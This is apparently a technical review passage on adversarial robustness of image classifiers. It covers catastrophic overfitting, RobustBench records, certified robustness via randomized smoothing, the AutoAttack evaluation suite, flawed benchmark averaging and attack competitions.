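Another shortcut is to attack the current weights, but with a single step. The fast gradient sign method moves nearly every input value up or down by the full permitted amount, so its examples come from a narrow set. With a large limit, Mądry's networks learned to classify those examples but had no robustness against projected gradient descent. With a small limit, the loss is often nearly linear across the permitted range, so a single step lands near the point that many steps would reach, and the resulting example is good enough to train on.

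The saving is tempting. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the cost of training with a ten-step attack at nine times that of ordinary training, so researchers have kept trying to make single-step training reliable. Its characteristic failure is catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness disappears suddenly partway through a run. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) gives results for two networks that both trained on single-step attacks at 8/255, one of which collapsed:

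| Accuracy | Not collapsed | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 67.0% | 78.0% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 33.5% | 73.0% |
| Projected gradient descent | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| AutoAttack | 26.0% | 0.0% |

At a perturbation limit of 12/255, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a collapsed network had 80.23% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00% under AutoAttack, while a network trained with a single-step method that avoided collapse had 71.12% and 32.13%. Someone who tested these networks only with the attack used in training would choose the collapsed one.

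### Watching a network collapse

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse batch by batch. In one run, accuracy against a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% between one pass through the training data and the next. More frequent measurements showed that the drop happened within 75 batches. Over one 100-batch stretch, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The single-step attack also stopped finding a useful direction. The cosine between its direction and that of a multi-step attack, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.82 to zero.

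To see why training doesn't repair the damage, Pan compared the network's weights w with a running average of them, w̄, which changes slowly and was still robust. Points on the line between the two are

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄),

with α running from 0 to 1. Along this line the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. On the lines that ended at collapsed weights, the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Training follows the slope of the loss, and in this direction there is almost no slope to push the weights back.

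To prevent collapse, Pan measures robustness on held-out images after every pass through the training data, using a ten-step attack, and replaces the weights with their running average whenever robustness drops too far below its best. Half the CIFAR-10 runs of Pan's single-step method collapsed without this safeguard. None collapsed with it, and the networks averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the safeguarded method scored 0.25 points higher than a multi-step reference while using about half the computation.

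The guard works only if the average it resets to is robust. In plain single-step training the average drifts too, and resetting to it fails, so Pan had to add loss terms that keep the network's outputs similar for the original and altered images. The check also has to use a strong enough attack, because a weak one can miss the collapse. One network's accuracy against a three-step attack rose to 86% as the network collapsed.

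### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training avoids the sudden collapse but has a slower problem, robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but peaks and then declines on new ones. The attack used in training still works, but the network increasingly learns to resist attacks on the particular images it has seen.

A common safeguard is to test each version of the network on held-out images with projected gradient descent, and keep the best one instead of the last. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that training with all-or-nothing labels often leads to robust overfitting. Softer labels, which give the wrong classes a small probability, can reduce it. More training images also help, since a network that trains on each image only once has less chance to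 memorise it.

### What the attacks left standing

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on published networks, gives the history on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. These entries each set a new record that has survived later attacks almost unchanged:

| Year | Images added to the training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (Mądry) | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra real images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
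| 2020 | Extra real images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Extra real images | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 (Bartoldson) | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% in 2017, and years of stronger attacks have lowered that result by less than two percentage points. A small drop after many serious attempts is much better evidence of robustness than a high score that nobody has tried to lower, though it isn't proof.

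*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), a comparison built on the same leaderboard, lists a different network as the most robust, with 75.28%. This is Bartoldson's network with an added component, MeanSparse. When a value inside the network is close to its average, MeanSparse replaces it with the average, which removes small variations that an attacker might exploit. It also makes the slope zero near the average, so gradient attacks get less information.

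MeanSparse's advantage disappeared under an adaptive attack. The attack used BPDA, which substitutes a smooth function for steps with useless gradients, and it lowered the robust accuracy of Bartoldson's network with MeanSparse from 75.28% to 73.10%. RobustBench lists the lower score as the best known figure, and it is 0.61 points below the figure for the same network without MeanSparse. The score for an older CIFAR-10 network with MeanSparse also fell, from 72.08% to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% without it. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench shows a fall from 44.78% to 42.25%, just under the 42.66% of the underlying network. These scores are all upper bounds, so they don't prove that MeanSparse makes a network weaker, but they leave no evidence that it helps.

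The later paper *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* describes a new last layer for Bartoldson's network that raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% in its own tests, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The layer compares an image's internal features with a reference point for each class and picks the class with the nearest one. Each reference point depends partly on the other images in the test batch, so an attacker who controls several of them might be able to change the prediction for another image. The tests included attacks adapted to the new layer, but the defence's designer wrote them, and RobustBench doesn't list the result. Given these caveats, 73.71% is the safer record for now.

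### Where the gains came from

The leaderboard has some fairly clean comparisons, because many entries share a network design, a training set or a research team.

Better training methods raised the robust accuracy of one network design, WideResNet-34-10, by about 14 points without extra training images. Mądry's version has 44.04% robust accuracy, a 2019 version has 53.08% and a 2022 version has 58.04%. The 2019 method, TRADES, trains on the original and altered images together, with a setting that controls the balance between accuracy on the originals and robustness to the alterations. Other methods vary the strength of the attack from image to image.

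Model size matters too. A 2021 project added one million synthetic images to the training data for each of four networks and got 56.66%, 60.73%, 64.20% and 64.58%, in order of increasing size. The largest network gained less than half a percentage point over the second largest.

Extra data had an even larger effect in a 2020 project. The large WideResNet-70-16 design reached 65.87% when trained with extra real images and 57.14% without them. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so later teams used image generators to produce more. The quality of the added images mattered as well as their number. On the smaller WideResNet-28-10, a 2021 entry with 100 million synthetic images scored 63.38%, while a 2023 entry with 20 million images from a better generator scored 67.31%. The training methods probably differed too, so image quality may not explain the whole gap.

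These gains don't simply add up, since a small network may not be able to make use of extra images. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore varied size, quantity and quality together. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from generators of different quality, and fitted the results to a formula:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the data grow, and E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. Better images lower E and change B, so image quality affects both the lowest reachable loss and how quickly the loss approaches it.

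The best way to divide extra computing between a larger network and more training images also depends on image quality. With the worst image generator, ten times the computing was best used on a network about 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as many images. With one of the best generators, the figures were about 3.6 and 2.7, because good images help more. Bartoldson and colleagues found that earlier record-holders had used computing inefficiently, and they matched the previous record with 20% less computing in training.

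Scaling helps networks less when they haven't had adversarial training. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image models on visible changes such as coloured masks and artistic styles. The attack success rate fell by an average of 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. The larger models also tended to have more data, so the figures don't cleanly separate the effects of data and model size. One family of models trained on carefully selected images did better than others that had far larger training sets.

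Researchers also continue to add parts to the network itself. Gonçalves and colleagues inserted a module that scales down some internal signals, and the robust accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network rose from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack and from 49.12% to 58.66% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent. They chose smooth operations to avoid masking gradients, but the module still seems to hinder projected gradient descent more than it removes adversarial examples. An attack designed for the module could therefore reduce the three-point gain under AutoAttack.

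### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues used their formula to predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computing. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end graphics processors. That is about a billion times what their record network needed, so they expect better algorithms and designs to help more than greater scale.

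They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that people would also get only about 90% of all the attacked images right. In roughly a tenth of cases the original label no longer fitted, as when an altered horse no longer looked like a horse. Earlier work they cite found that adversarial examples made on hardened networks fool people more easily, so the problem may grow as networks improve.

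If that estimate is right, a score of 73.71% is closer to the best possible result than it looks, and a network that matched human judgement perfectly would still lose about ten points. The agreement between the human study and the computed ceiling is suggestive, but neither figure is precise. The study was small, and the ceiling was computed by extending a curve well beyond any network the researchers trained.

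### What robustness costs on ordinary images

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy but rarely say what an ordinary network would have achieved. Bunzel worked out the difference for 186 networks from RobustBench. The table gives the average loss in clean accuracy, in percentage points:

| Test | Networks | Loss against the best ordinary network | Loss against an ordinary network of the same design |
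|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column better isolates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary networks often use newer designs. However, Bunzel could find an exact match for only 90 of the 186 networks, including just ten on CIFAR-100. The accuracies of the ordinary networks also come from published papers and code collections, so they reflect differences in training that a controlled experiment would remove.

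Averages over old and new networks overstate how much accuracy on unaltered images robust networks now lose. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks are on average 5.85 percentage points less accurate on these images than the best ordinary network. That gap can still matter. Bartoldson's network gets 6.32% of unaltered images wrong, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary network, so a user who never meets an attacker would see more than twelve times as many mistakes.

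Researchers disagree about whether some loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues which concludes that it is. Suppose, for example, that each input has one solid clue that points to the right class 90% of the time and that an attacker can't alter. It also has 101 independent faint clues, each right 60% of the time, and an attacker can reverse all of them with small changes. A classifier that takes a majority vote of the faint clues is right about 98% of the time, but an attacker can make it wrong every time. A classifier that uses only the solid clue is right 90% of the time with or without an attack. No training method can reach 98% on ordinary inputs without using the faint clues, and using them makes the classifier vulnerable to attack.

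It is unclear whether photographs are like this. Bunzel also cites Pang and colleagues, who argue that a better definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy. The images that people misread partly support that view. If a permitted change turns a horse into something else, "horse" is still the correct answer under the usual definition, so a classifier that correctly identifies the changed image is marked wrong.

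The leaderboard also gives no sign that robustness requires a fixed loss of clean accuracy. Between Mądry's network and Bartoldson's, clean accuracy rose by 6.5 points and robust accuracy by nearly 30, so much of the early loss must have come from small networks, too little data and poor training methods. One entry that mixes a robust network with an ordinary one has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. But none of the 186 entries matches the clean accuracy of the best ordinary network, and on CIFAR-100 the gap is still very large. Every method tried so far loses some clean accuracy, and the smallest possible loss is unknown.

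### Proving that no attack exists

Certified robustness replaces the search for adversarial examples with a proof that there are none within a given distance. One way to prove this is to calculate with ranges. Suppose two pixels have values 0.5 and 0.2, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The first then lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. If the network computes twice the first minus the second, the result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this through every layer gives a range for each class's final score. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change can alter the answer.

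The ranges include every possible value but are often too wide. A network that subtracts a pixel from itself always gets zero, but if the pixel can vary by 0.1 in either direction, a calculation that treats the two copies separately gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up over many layers until the proof fails even for robust images. Designers can train a network to keep its ranges narrow, but this restricts what it can learn.

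Randomized smoothing avoids following ranges through the network. RobustBench cites a 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues on this method as an example of concrete provable guarantees. It works with any classifier:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify every noisy copy.
3. Answer with the class that gets the most votes.
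4. Use the shares of the vote to compute a radius within which the answer cannot change.

If the top class has probability p₁ under the noise and the runner-up has probability p₂, the radius in the L2 norm is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

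The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. If the attacker moves the image by a distance r, the top class's probability can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ), and the runner-up's can't rise above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + r/σ). In the example, a change of 0.3 could at worst lower the top class from 90% to about 75% and raise the runner-up from 10% to about 25%. At 0.64 both could reach 50%, so the guarantee ends there. Below that distance, the guarantee holds however the attacker found the change, including by methods not yet invented.

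Nobody can compute the two probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates them from a sample and allows for sampling error. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that the true probability of that label is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5, that limits the radius to about 1.23. Proving a larger radius takes more copies, each requiring another run of the network.

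More noise increases the radius for the same vote shares, but makes the picture harder to recognise. Noise of 0.5 is severe on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Cleaning the picture or retraining the network can help, but the noise still destroys information that an ordinary classifier would use.

### Certified and measured robustness compared

A radius of 0.64 covers the usual L2 limit on CIFAR-10, which is 0.5, but not the L-infinity limit of 8/255. An attacker who changes all 3,072 numbers in a picture by the same amount reaches an L2 distance of 0.64 when each change is just under 3/255. Covering every change within that L-infinity limit takes an L2 radius of 1.74, and with σ = 0.5 the top class would need about 99.97% of the vote.

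Only one network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list at 8/255 comes with a figure for provable robustness. It dates from 2020, so newer methods may do better. Here it is beside the strongest network without a proof:

| | Clean accuracy | Proved robust | Robust under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable network, 2020 | 44.73% | 32.24% | 32.64% |
| Bartoldson, 2024 | 93.68% | No proof | 73.71% |

The proved and measured figures for the 2020 network are only 0.4 points apart, so later attacks can barely lower the measured one. Bartoldson's network has no proved minimum, but a new attack would have to lower its measured figure by more than 41 points to reach the 2020 network's proved figure, and no attack on plain adversarial training has caused nearly so large a drop since 2017. Bartoldson's network is very probably the more robust of the two, and it is far more accurate. Someone who needs a guarantee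 would still have to choose the 2020 network, even though it gets more than half of unaltered images wrong.

A certificate guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same, so a certified answer can still be wrong. Results therefore have to count only images that are both classified correctly and certified, which is how the 32.24% was calculated.

The guarantee also covers only the kinds of changes considered in the proof, so a proof about small pixel changes doesn't apply to a rotated picture or a partly covered road sign. A smoothing certificate applies to the network's vote over noisy copies of an image, so a defender who runs the network just once on the original to save time loses the protection. There is also a small chance that an unlucky sample of noisy copies produces a false certificate, and the defender has to repeat the calculation for every new picture.

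## Comparing defences on a common benchmark

A robust accuracy depends on the attack that produced it, and the team that proposes a defence usually chooses the attack, the number of steps and the step size. Two figures from separate papers may therefore differ because one team attacked harder. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran the same attacks on 49 published networks and compared the results with the original papers. Here are five of the CIFAR-10 networks, all tested at 8/255:

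| Training method | Robust accuracy in the original paper | Under the same attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Adversarial training with extra real images | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 29.35% |
| Adversarial training after pre-training | 57.4% | 54.92% |

Under the same attacks, the pre-trained network came second, although the five papers' own results ranked it last and adversarial interpolation first. The three networks whose accuracy fell furthest ended up below Mądry's much older network, which kept 44.04% accuracy.

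### Four attacks that need no tuning

Croce and Hein named their set of attacks AutoAttack. They wanted a test that anyone could run without adjusting it to the defence, because a badly chosen setting can make an attack fail and a defence look strong. It consists of four attacks:

- Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size, runs for 100 steps on the ordinary training loss.
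- Auto-PGD runs again with a different loss, aiming at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB uses gradients to look for the smallest change that moves the image into another class, again for nine classes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps the ones that help and stops after 5,000 queries.

Auto-PGD begins with steps of twice the permitted limit. At a limit of 8/255, that is 16/255, enough to cross the whole permitted range in one move. In a run of 100 steps it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halves the step size if either of these is true:

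- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The best loss hasn't improved since the last check, and the step size wasn't halved then.

For example, the first two checks are 19 steps apart, so at least 15 of those steps must raise the loss to meet the first condition. After each halving, the attack returns to the best point it has found. Large early steps let it explore, and smaller ones refine the result. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of projected gradient descent that used fixed step sizes. With the ordinary loss, it beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 networks. The exceptions were mainly networks with masked gradients, where very large fixed steps worked best.

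The second loss deals with the problem that defensive distillation had exposed, in which very large logits make the gradient vanish. It is the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 7 and 2, the loss is −3/8. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −300/800, which is also −3/8, so scaling up a network's outputs can't make the gradient of this loss vanish. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets a chosen wrong class.

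This loss accounts for much of the reordering in the table. Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss reduced the adversarial interpolation network's accuracy only to 71.40%, which was higher than its designers had reported, while Auto-PGD with the new loss reduced it to 37.54%.

AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 networks. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the original result, which had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on defences that make random choices, averaging 20 gradients at each step, and found lower robust accuracy than reported in all nine.

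Those results show that AutoAttack was stronger than earlier attacks, but not how many adversarial examples it still missed. For one MNIST network, we can limit that number because its robust accuracy is proven to be at least 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 93.96%, so a stronger attack could lower it by at most another 0.64 percentage points.

### Why the average is the wrong score

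AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones, and counts an image as robust only if it survives all four. Suppose three attacks are each run on the same ten images and fool three, four and two of them, with no overlap. Accuracy under the separate attacks is 70%, 60% and 80%, which averages 70%. But together the attacks fool nine of the ten images, so robust accuracy is 10%.

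Averaging can also put the wrong defence first. These are Croce and Hein's results for two CIFAR-10 networks at almost identical size limits:

| | k-Winners Take All | Curvature regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, ordinary loss | 39.99% | 41.72% |
| Auto-PGD, new loss | 32.34% | 38.50% |
| FAB | 79.28% | 38.97% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% | 47.69% |
| Average of the four | 43.0% | 41.7% |
| Images that survive all four | 18.50% | 38.50% |

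FAB failed completely against k-Winners Take All, leaving its accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on clean inputs. This raises the defence's average accuracy across attacks enough to put it ahead of the stronger network. Adding more attacks that don't work on a defence would raise its average further.

Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a well-known platform for comparing many combinations of attacks and defences, at the 2019 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. For CIFAR-10, they made the mistake of highlighting a defence called NAT because it had the highest average security. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, Carlini (2019) objected that actual attacks had already left NAT less accurate than Mądry's adversarial training under every measure of distance.

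The averages also mixed threat models, so they didn't describe any realistic attacker. According to Carlini, a DEEPSEC score of 60% meant that an attacker would fail 60% of the time if they chose the L-infinity norm half the time, L2 45% of the time and a limit on the number of changed pixels the other 5%, then picked one of the matching attacks at random.

Even with a better counting rule, the study would have been unreliable. Ling and colleagues had prepared their attacks on undefended networks and replayed them against the defended ones, so the attacks weren't adapted to any defence. Some of the attacks were also faulty. Their fast gradient sign method fooled an MNIST network 30.4% of the time, while Carlini's own version fooled the same network 66% of the time. When they implemented Mądry's defence, they used too small a network, trained it for 20 passes through the data instead of 83,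 and mixed unaltered images into the training data.

The comparison of attacks was also misleading, because the success rates were calculated on different sets of images. Against adversarial training, a one-step attack succeeded 39% of the time and its stronger many-step version only 16.3%. The first figure came from 134 images that had already fooled the undefended network, and the second from 1,000, so the one-step attack succeeded on about 52 images and the many-step attack on about 163.

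RobustBench also ranks classifiers on images spoiled by things like blur or bad weather. For these images, it averages results over the types of damage, which is reasonable because nobody is choosing the inputs.

### What RobustBench admits and how it keeps score

Earlier attempts at a common ranking had practical problems. Two contests had fixed deadlines and so captured only the best defences of their day. A site called RobustML relied on outsiders to send in attacks, and too few did. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, therefore chose to run AutoAttack on every entry and to restrict which defences could enter. They exclude three kinds of classifier:

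- Classifiers whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, for example because they round their inputs. Gradient attacks fail on these, and the remedies differ from one defence to the next.
- Classifiers that make random choices. Averaging gradients often works but isn't always enough, and the same image can be right on one run and wrong on another, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
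- Classifiers that run an optimisation each time they classify something, such as a search for a cleaner version of the image. Computing gradients through the search is very difficult or very expensive.

These rules exclude some good ideas. RobustBench says that the excluded kinds of defence seldom improve robustness, but it recognizes an exception for random defences with proofs, such as randomized smoothing. Its founders decided that reliable figures mattered more than accepting more kinds of defence, and promised to relax the rules if someone found a standard test for the excluded kinds.

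An entry needs a public paper, and its designers must share the trained network so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers may list a network they haven't received, but they mark it as unverified.

The leaderboard ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced, which it lists beside the AutoAttack figure. A program also warns of a possible overestimate when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points further than the gradient attacks did, since an attack without gradients shouldn't find much that they missed. For the k-Winners network in the table above, the further drop was more than 10 points. The maintainers then gave Square Attack 30 random starts instead of one, which cut the network's robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%, compared with the 52.4% its designers had reported.

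The gap between the two columns gives a rough idea of how far to trust AutoAttack. On the CIFAR-10 list at 8/255, RobustBench shows a lower figure from another attack for 16 of the 98 defended networks. The difference is less than 0.4 points for 12 of them. The four with large differences are k-Winners Take All, the two networks with MeanSparse, and a network with a component called a neural ODE, which fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. All four rely on an unusual component inside the network and not just on how it was trained. The figures for the other 82 networks may be accurate, or nobody may have tried hard to lower them.

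The list is also ageing. Neither of the CIFAR-10 lists that Bunzel used had a network from later than 2024.

### Defences that adapt to each input

The neural ODE was one of nine defences re-tested by Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. All nine do extra work on each image as it arrives, either by altering the image before classification or by adjusting the network. In principle this gives the defender a late move of their own. The results on CIFAR-10 were poor:

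| Defence | Reported | Re-tested | Same network without it | Times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversaries | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 |
| Score-based purification | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 |
| Hedge Defense | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 |
| Latent distribution training with input repair | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4 |
| Reversal with natural supervision | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 |
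| Neural ODE | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 |
| AID-Purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 |
| Closed-loop control (at 2/255) | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59 |

None of the five defences built on an already robust network improved it. Four scored lower than the network alone, but mostly by a point or two on 1,000 images, which is weak evidence that they did harm.

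AutoAttack's default output had misled some of the designers. The neural ODE's designers had also used AutoAttack to prepare images on the plain network, then tested the defended network on them. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool the network or when the network had already misclassified the image. The plain network withstood the attack on 53.9% of images, so more than half of the images AutoAttack returned were unaltered. In the re-test, the defended network's accuracy on images prepared this way was 60.9%. The researchers then saved the altered version of each image with the highest loss, whether or not it had fooled the plain network, and accuracy fell to 52.2%.

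The same default explains an odd result for reversal with natural supervision. In its designers' tests, the defence had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (67.79%) than under a single, much simpler attack (63.83%).

Anti-adversaries failed for a different reason. The defence changes each image to make the classifier more confident in the answer it already gives. This hides the scores that an attacker would follow, but it almost never changes the answer. RayS, an attack that uses only the final label, reduced accuracy to the same level with the defence as without it.

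Closed-loop control adjusts the signals inside a network as it runs, and its designers had argued that an adaptive attack on it was infeasible. Croce and colleagues trained their own copy, which kept 34.5% accuracy under the kind of test the designers had used. They then used the defence's final adjustments to compute an approximate gradient, and an attack with this gradient reduced accuracy to 9.5%. Auto-PGD with the same approximation reduced it to 5.6%.

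No single attack worked best against all nine defences, so the researchers recommend a list of things to try rather than a new standard suite of attacks. They still think the approach could work, particularly if any computation the defender adds forces an attacker to add even more.

### A fixed suite becomes a target

Once everyone uses the same test, designers have a reason to keep adjusting a defence until it scores well. Some adjustments will make the network more robust, while others will raise the score only by making AutoAttack worse at finding the network's adversarial examples. RobustBench asks outsiders for adaptive attacks partly for this reason.

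Newer general-purpose attacks can expose some of the difference. Talluri cites one, Margin Decomposition, that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. It targets a kind of gradient masking in which one term of the loss has a much larger gradient than the others and pulls the search in a poor direction. Talluri also cites evidence that TRADES can mask gradients under certain training settings, so a familiar training method doesn't guarantee that AutoAttack will work.

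The suite also tests only one kind of change at a time. In Talluri's own tests of leading networks, robust accuracy averaged over several norms was 23.5 points higher than the worst case. In another benchmark that Talluri describes, 16 networks were tested against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. The networks did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the worst combination.

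### Benchmarking the attacks

Attacks are easier to compare fairly than defences because anyone can check the altered images they produce. Of two attacks on the same network, the better one reduces accuracy more, provided both used similar computing time and kept their changes to the images within the allowed limit.

The choice of networks matters, however. For years researchers tested new attacks mainly on two defences, Mądry's and TRADES. In RobustBench's early comparison on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, the best attack was only 0.03 points ahead of the second, which was 0.04 ahead of the third. These gaps hardly distinguish the attacks, and Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks were overfitted to those two networks, so they released more than 80 trained networks for testing both attacks and defences. Newer benchmarks also score AI agents as attackers.

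*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used RobustBench in this way. Its method, AutoAE, automatically builds a sequence of attacks from AutoAttack's components, aiming to fool the classifier on as many images as possible in few steps. An earlier method also searched for good sequences, but its users had to set the sequence length and decide how to weigh success against computing time.

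Better attacks may find few errors in conventionally trained networks that existing attacks miss. MALT, a newer attack, lowered the robust accuracy of the top entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one test image in 10,000.

### When the standard suite is enough

AutoAttack is good enough for comparing networks that differ in training, size or data, provided they have usable gradients and make no random choices. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) used it to compare 150 versions of a small network that differed only in the shape of their activation function, the curve that a network applies to its internal signals. Robust accuracy was highest when the curve's sharpest bend fell within a certain range, and the pattern held for another network design, two other training methods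 and a second dataset. Designing a separate attack for each of the 150 networks would have been impractical, and the conclusion depends on the pattern across networks rather than on any single score. They trained each version only once, though, so small differences between versions with similar curves may be due to chance.

AutoAttack is only a first test for a defence with a new component. A low score shows that the defence is weak, because the adversarial examples are real. If the score is high, researchers should still attack the component itself and compare the result with the same network without it. Even a small gain needs this check, since an adaptive attack erased the one reported for MeanSparse.

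## Running contests and repeated rounds with human attackers

AutoAttack runs the same way on every defence, so someone still has to study an unusual component to find its weaknesses. Contests recruit such people with a prize or a place on a leaderboard. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) rank contest evidence as weaker than a proof but stronger than a defender's own tests, because independent teams build the attacks and want them to succeed. Contest evidence is stronger than the defender's tests only if the rules let the attackers do their best.

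### Choices in designing a contest

If both sides submit by the same deadline, attackers have to guess which defences they will face, and a defence can win by stopping the attacks most people are likely to send. If the organisers publish the defences first, attackers can design an attack for each one. Repeated rounds let both sides respond to what they learned in the previous round, but nobody can respond to the final entries.

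These are the rules of five contests:

| Contest | Who moves last | What attackers can use | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 | Neither side | No access to rival defences | Average over all opponents |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges, 2017 | Attackers | Design and training code, later the weights | Accuracy under the best single attack |
| NIPS 2018 | Neither side, as models and attacks meet repeatedly | The model's answers to 1,000 queries per image | Size of the change that fools the model |
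| Unrestricted examples, proposed 2018 | Attackers, for 90 days | Everything | One confident mistake |
| Malware, 2020 | Attackers | Black-box access | Share of malware samples that get past |

The scoring rule affects which defences people build. Averaging over all attacks favours a defence that stops the common ones, even if one attack defeats it almost completely. A rule that a defence loses after a single mistake is much closer to what a security engineer cares about, but it may make the contest too hard for anyone to win.

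Prizes also affect which defences attackers work on. If an attack's score is its average success rate against a hundred defences, raising its success rate against one strong defence by 50 percentage points adds only half a point to the score. Organisers who want attackers to focus on the strongest defences have to offer prizes specifically for breaking them.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain, a research group at Google, ran this contest for NIPS, a machine learning conference. Teams submitted programs in three tracks: defences, untargeted attacks and targeted attacks. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret photographs in batches of 100. Each batch had an L-infinity limit of 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps out of 255. The organisers trimmed any change that went over the limit, then ran every defence on the resulting images. Each program had 500 seconds per batch. Three optional practice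 rounds came before the final, which had 107 defences, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted attacks.

| Defence | Place | Average accuracy | Accuracy under its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Anil Thomas | 3 | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organisers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

Ranking by the last column, which Kurakin and colleagues calculated after the contest, would have put the 24th-placed defence first. The winner's score implies that 145 attacks counted and that the winning defence made about 34,000 mistakes. A single attack caused about 4,400 of them, compared with an average of 234 per attack. Even 53.6% overstates robustness, because it counts only one attack at a time.

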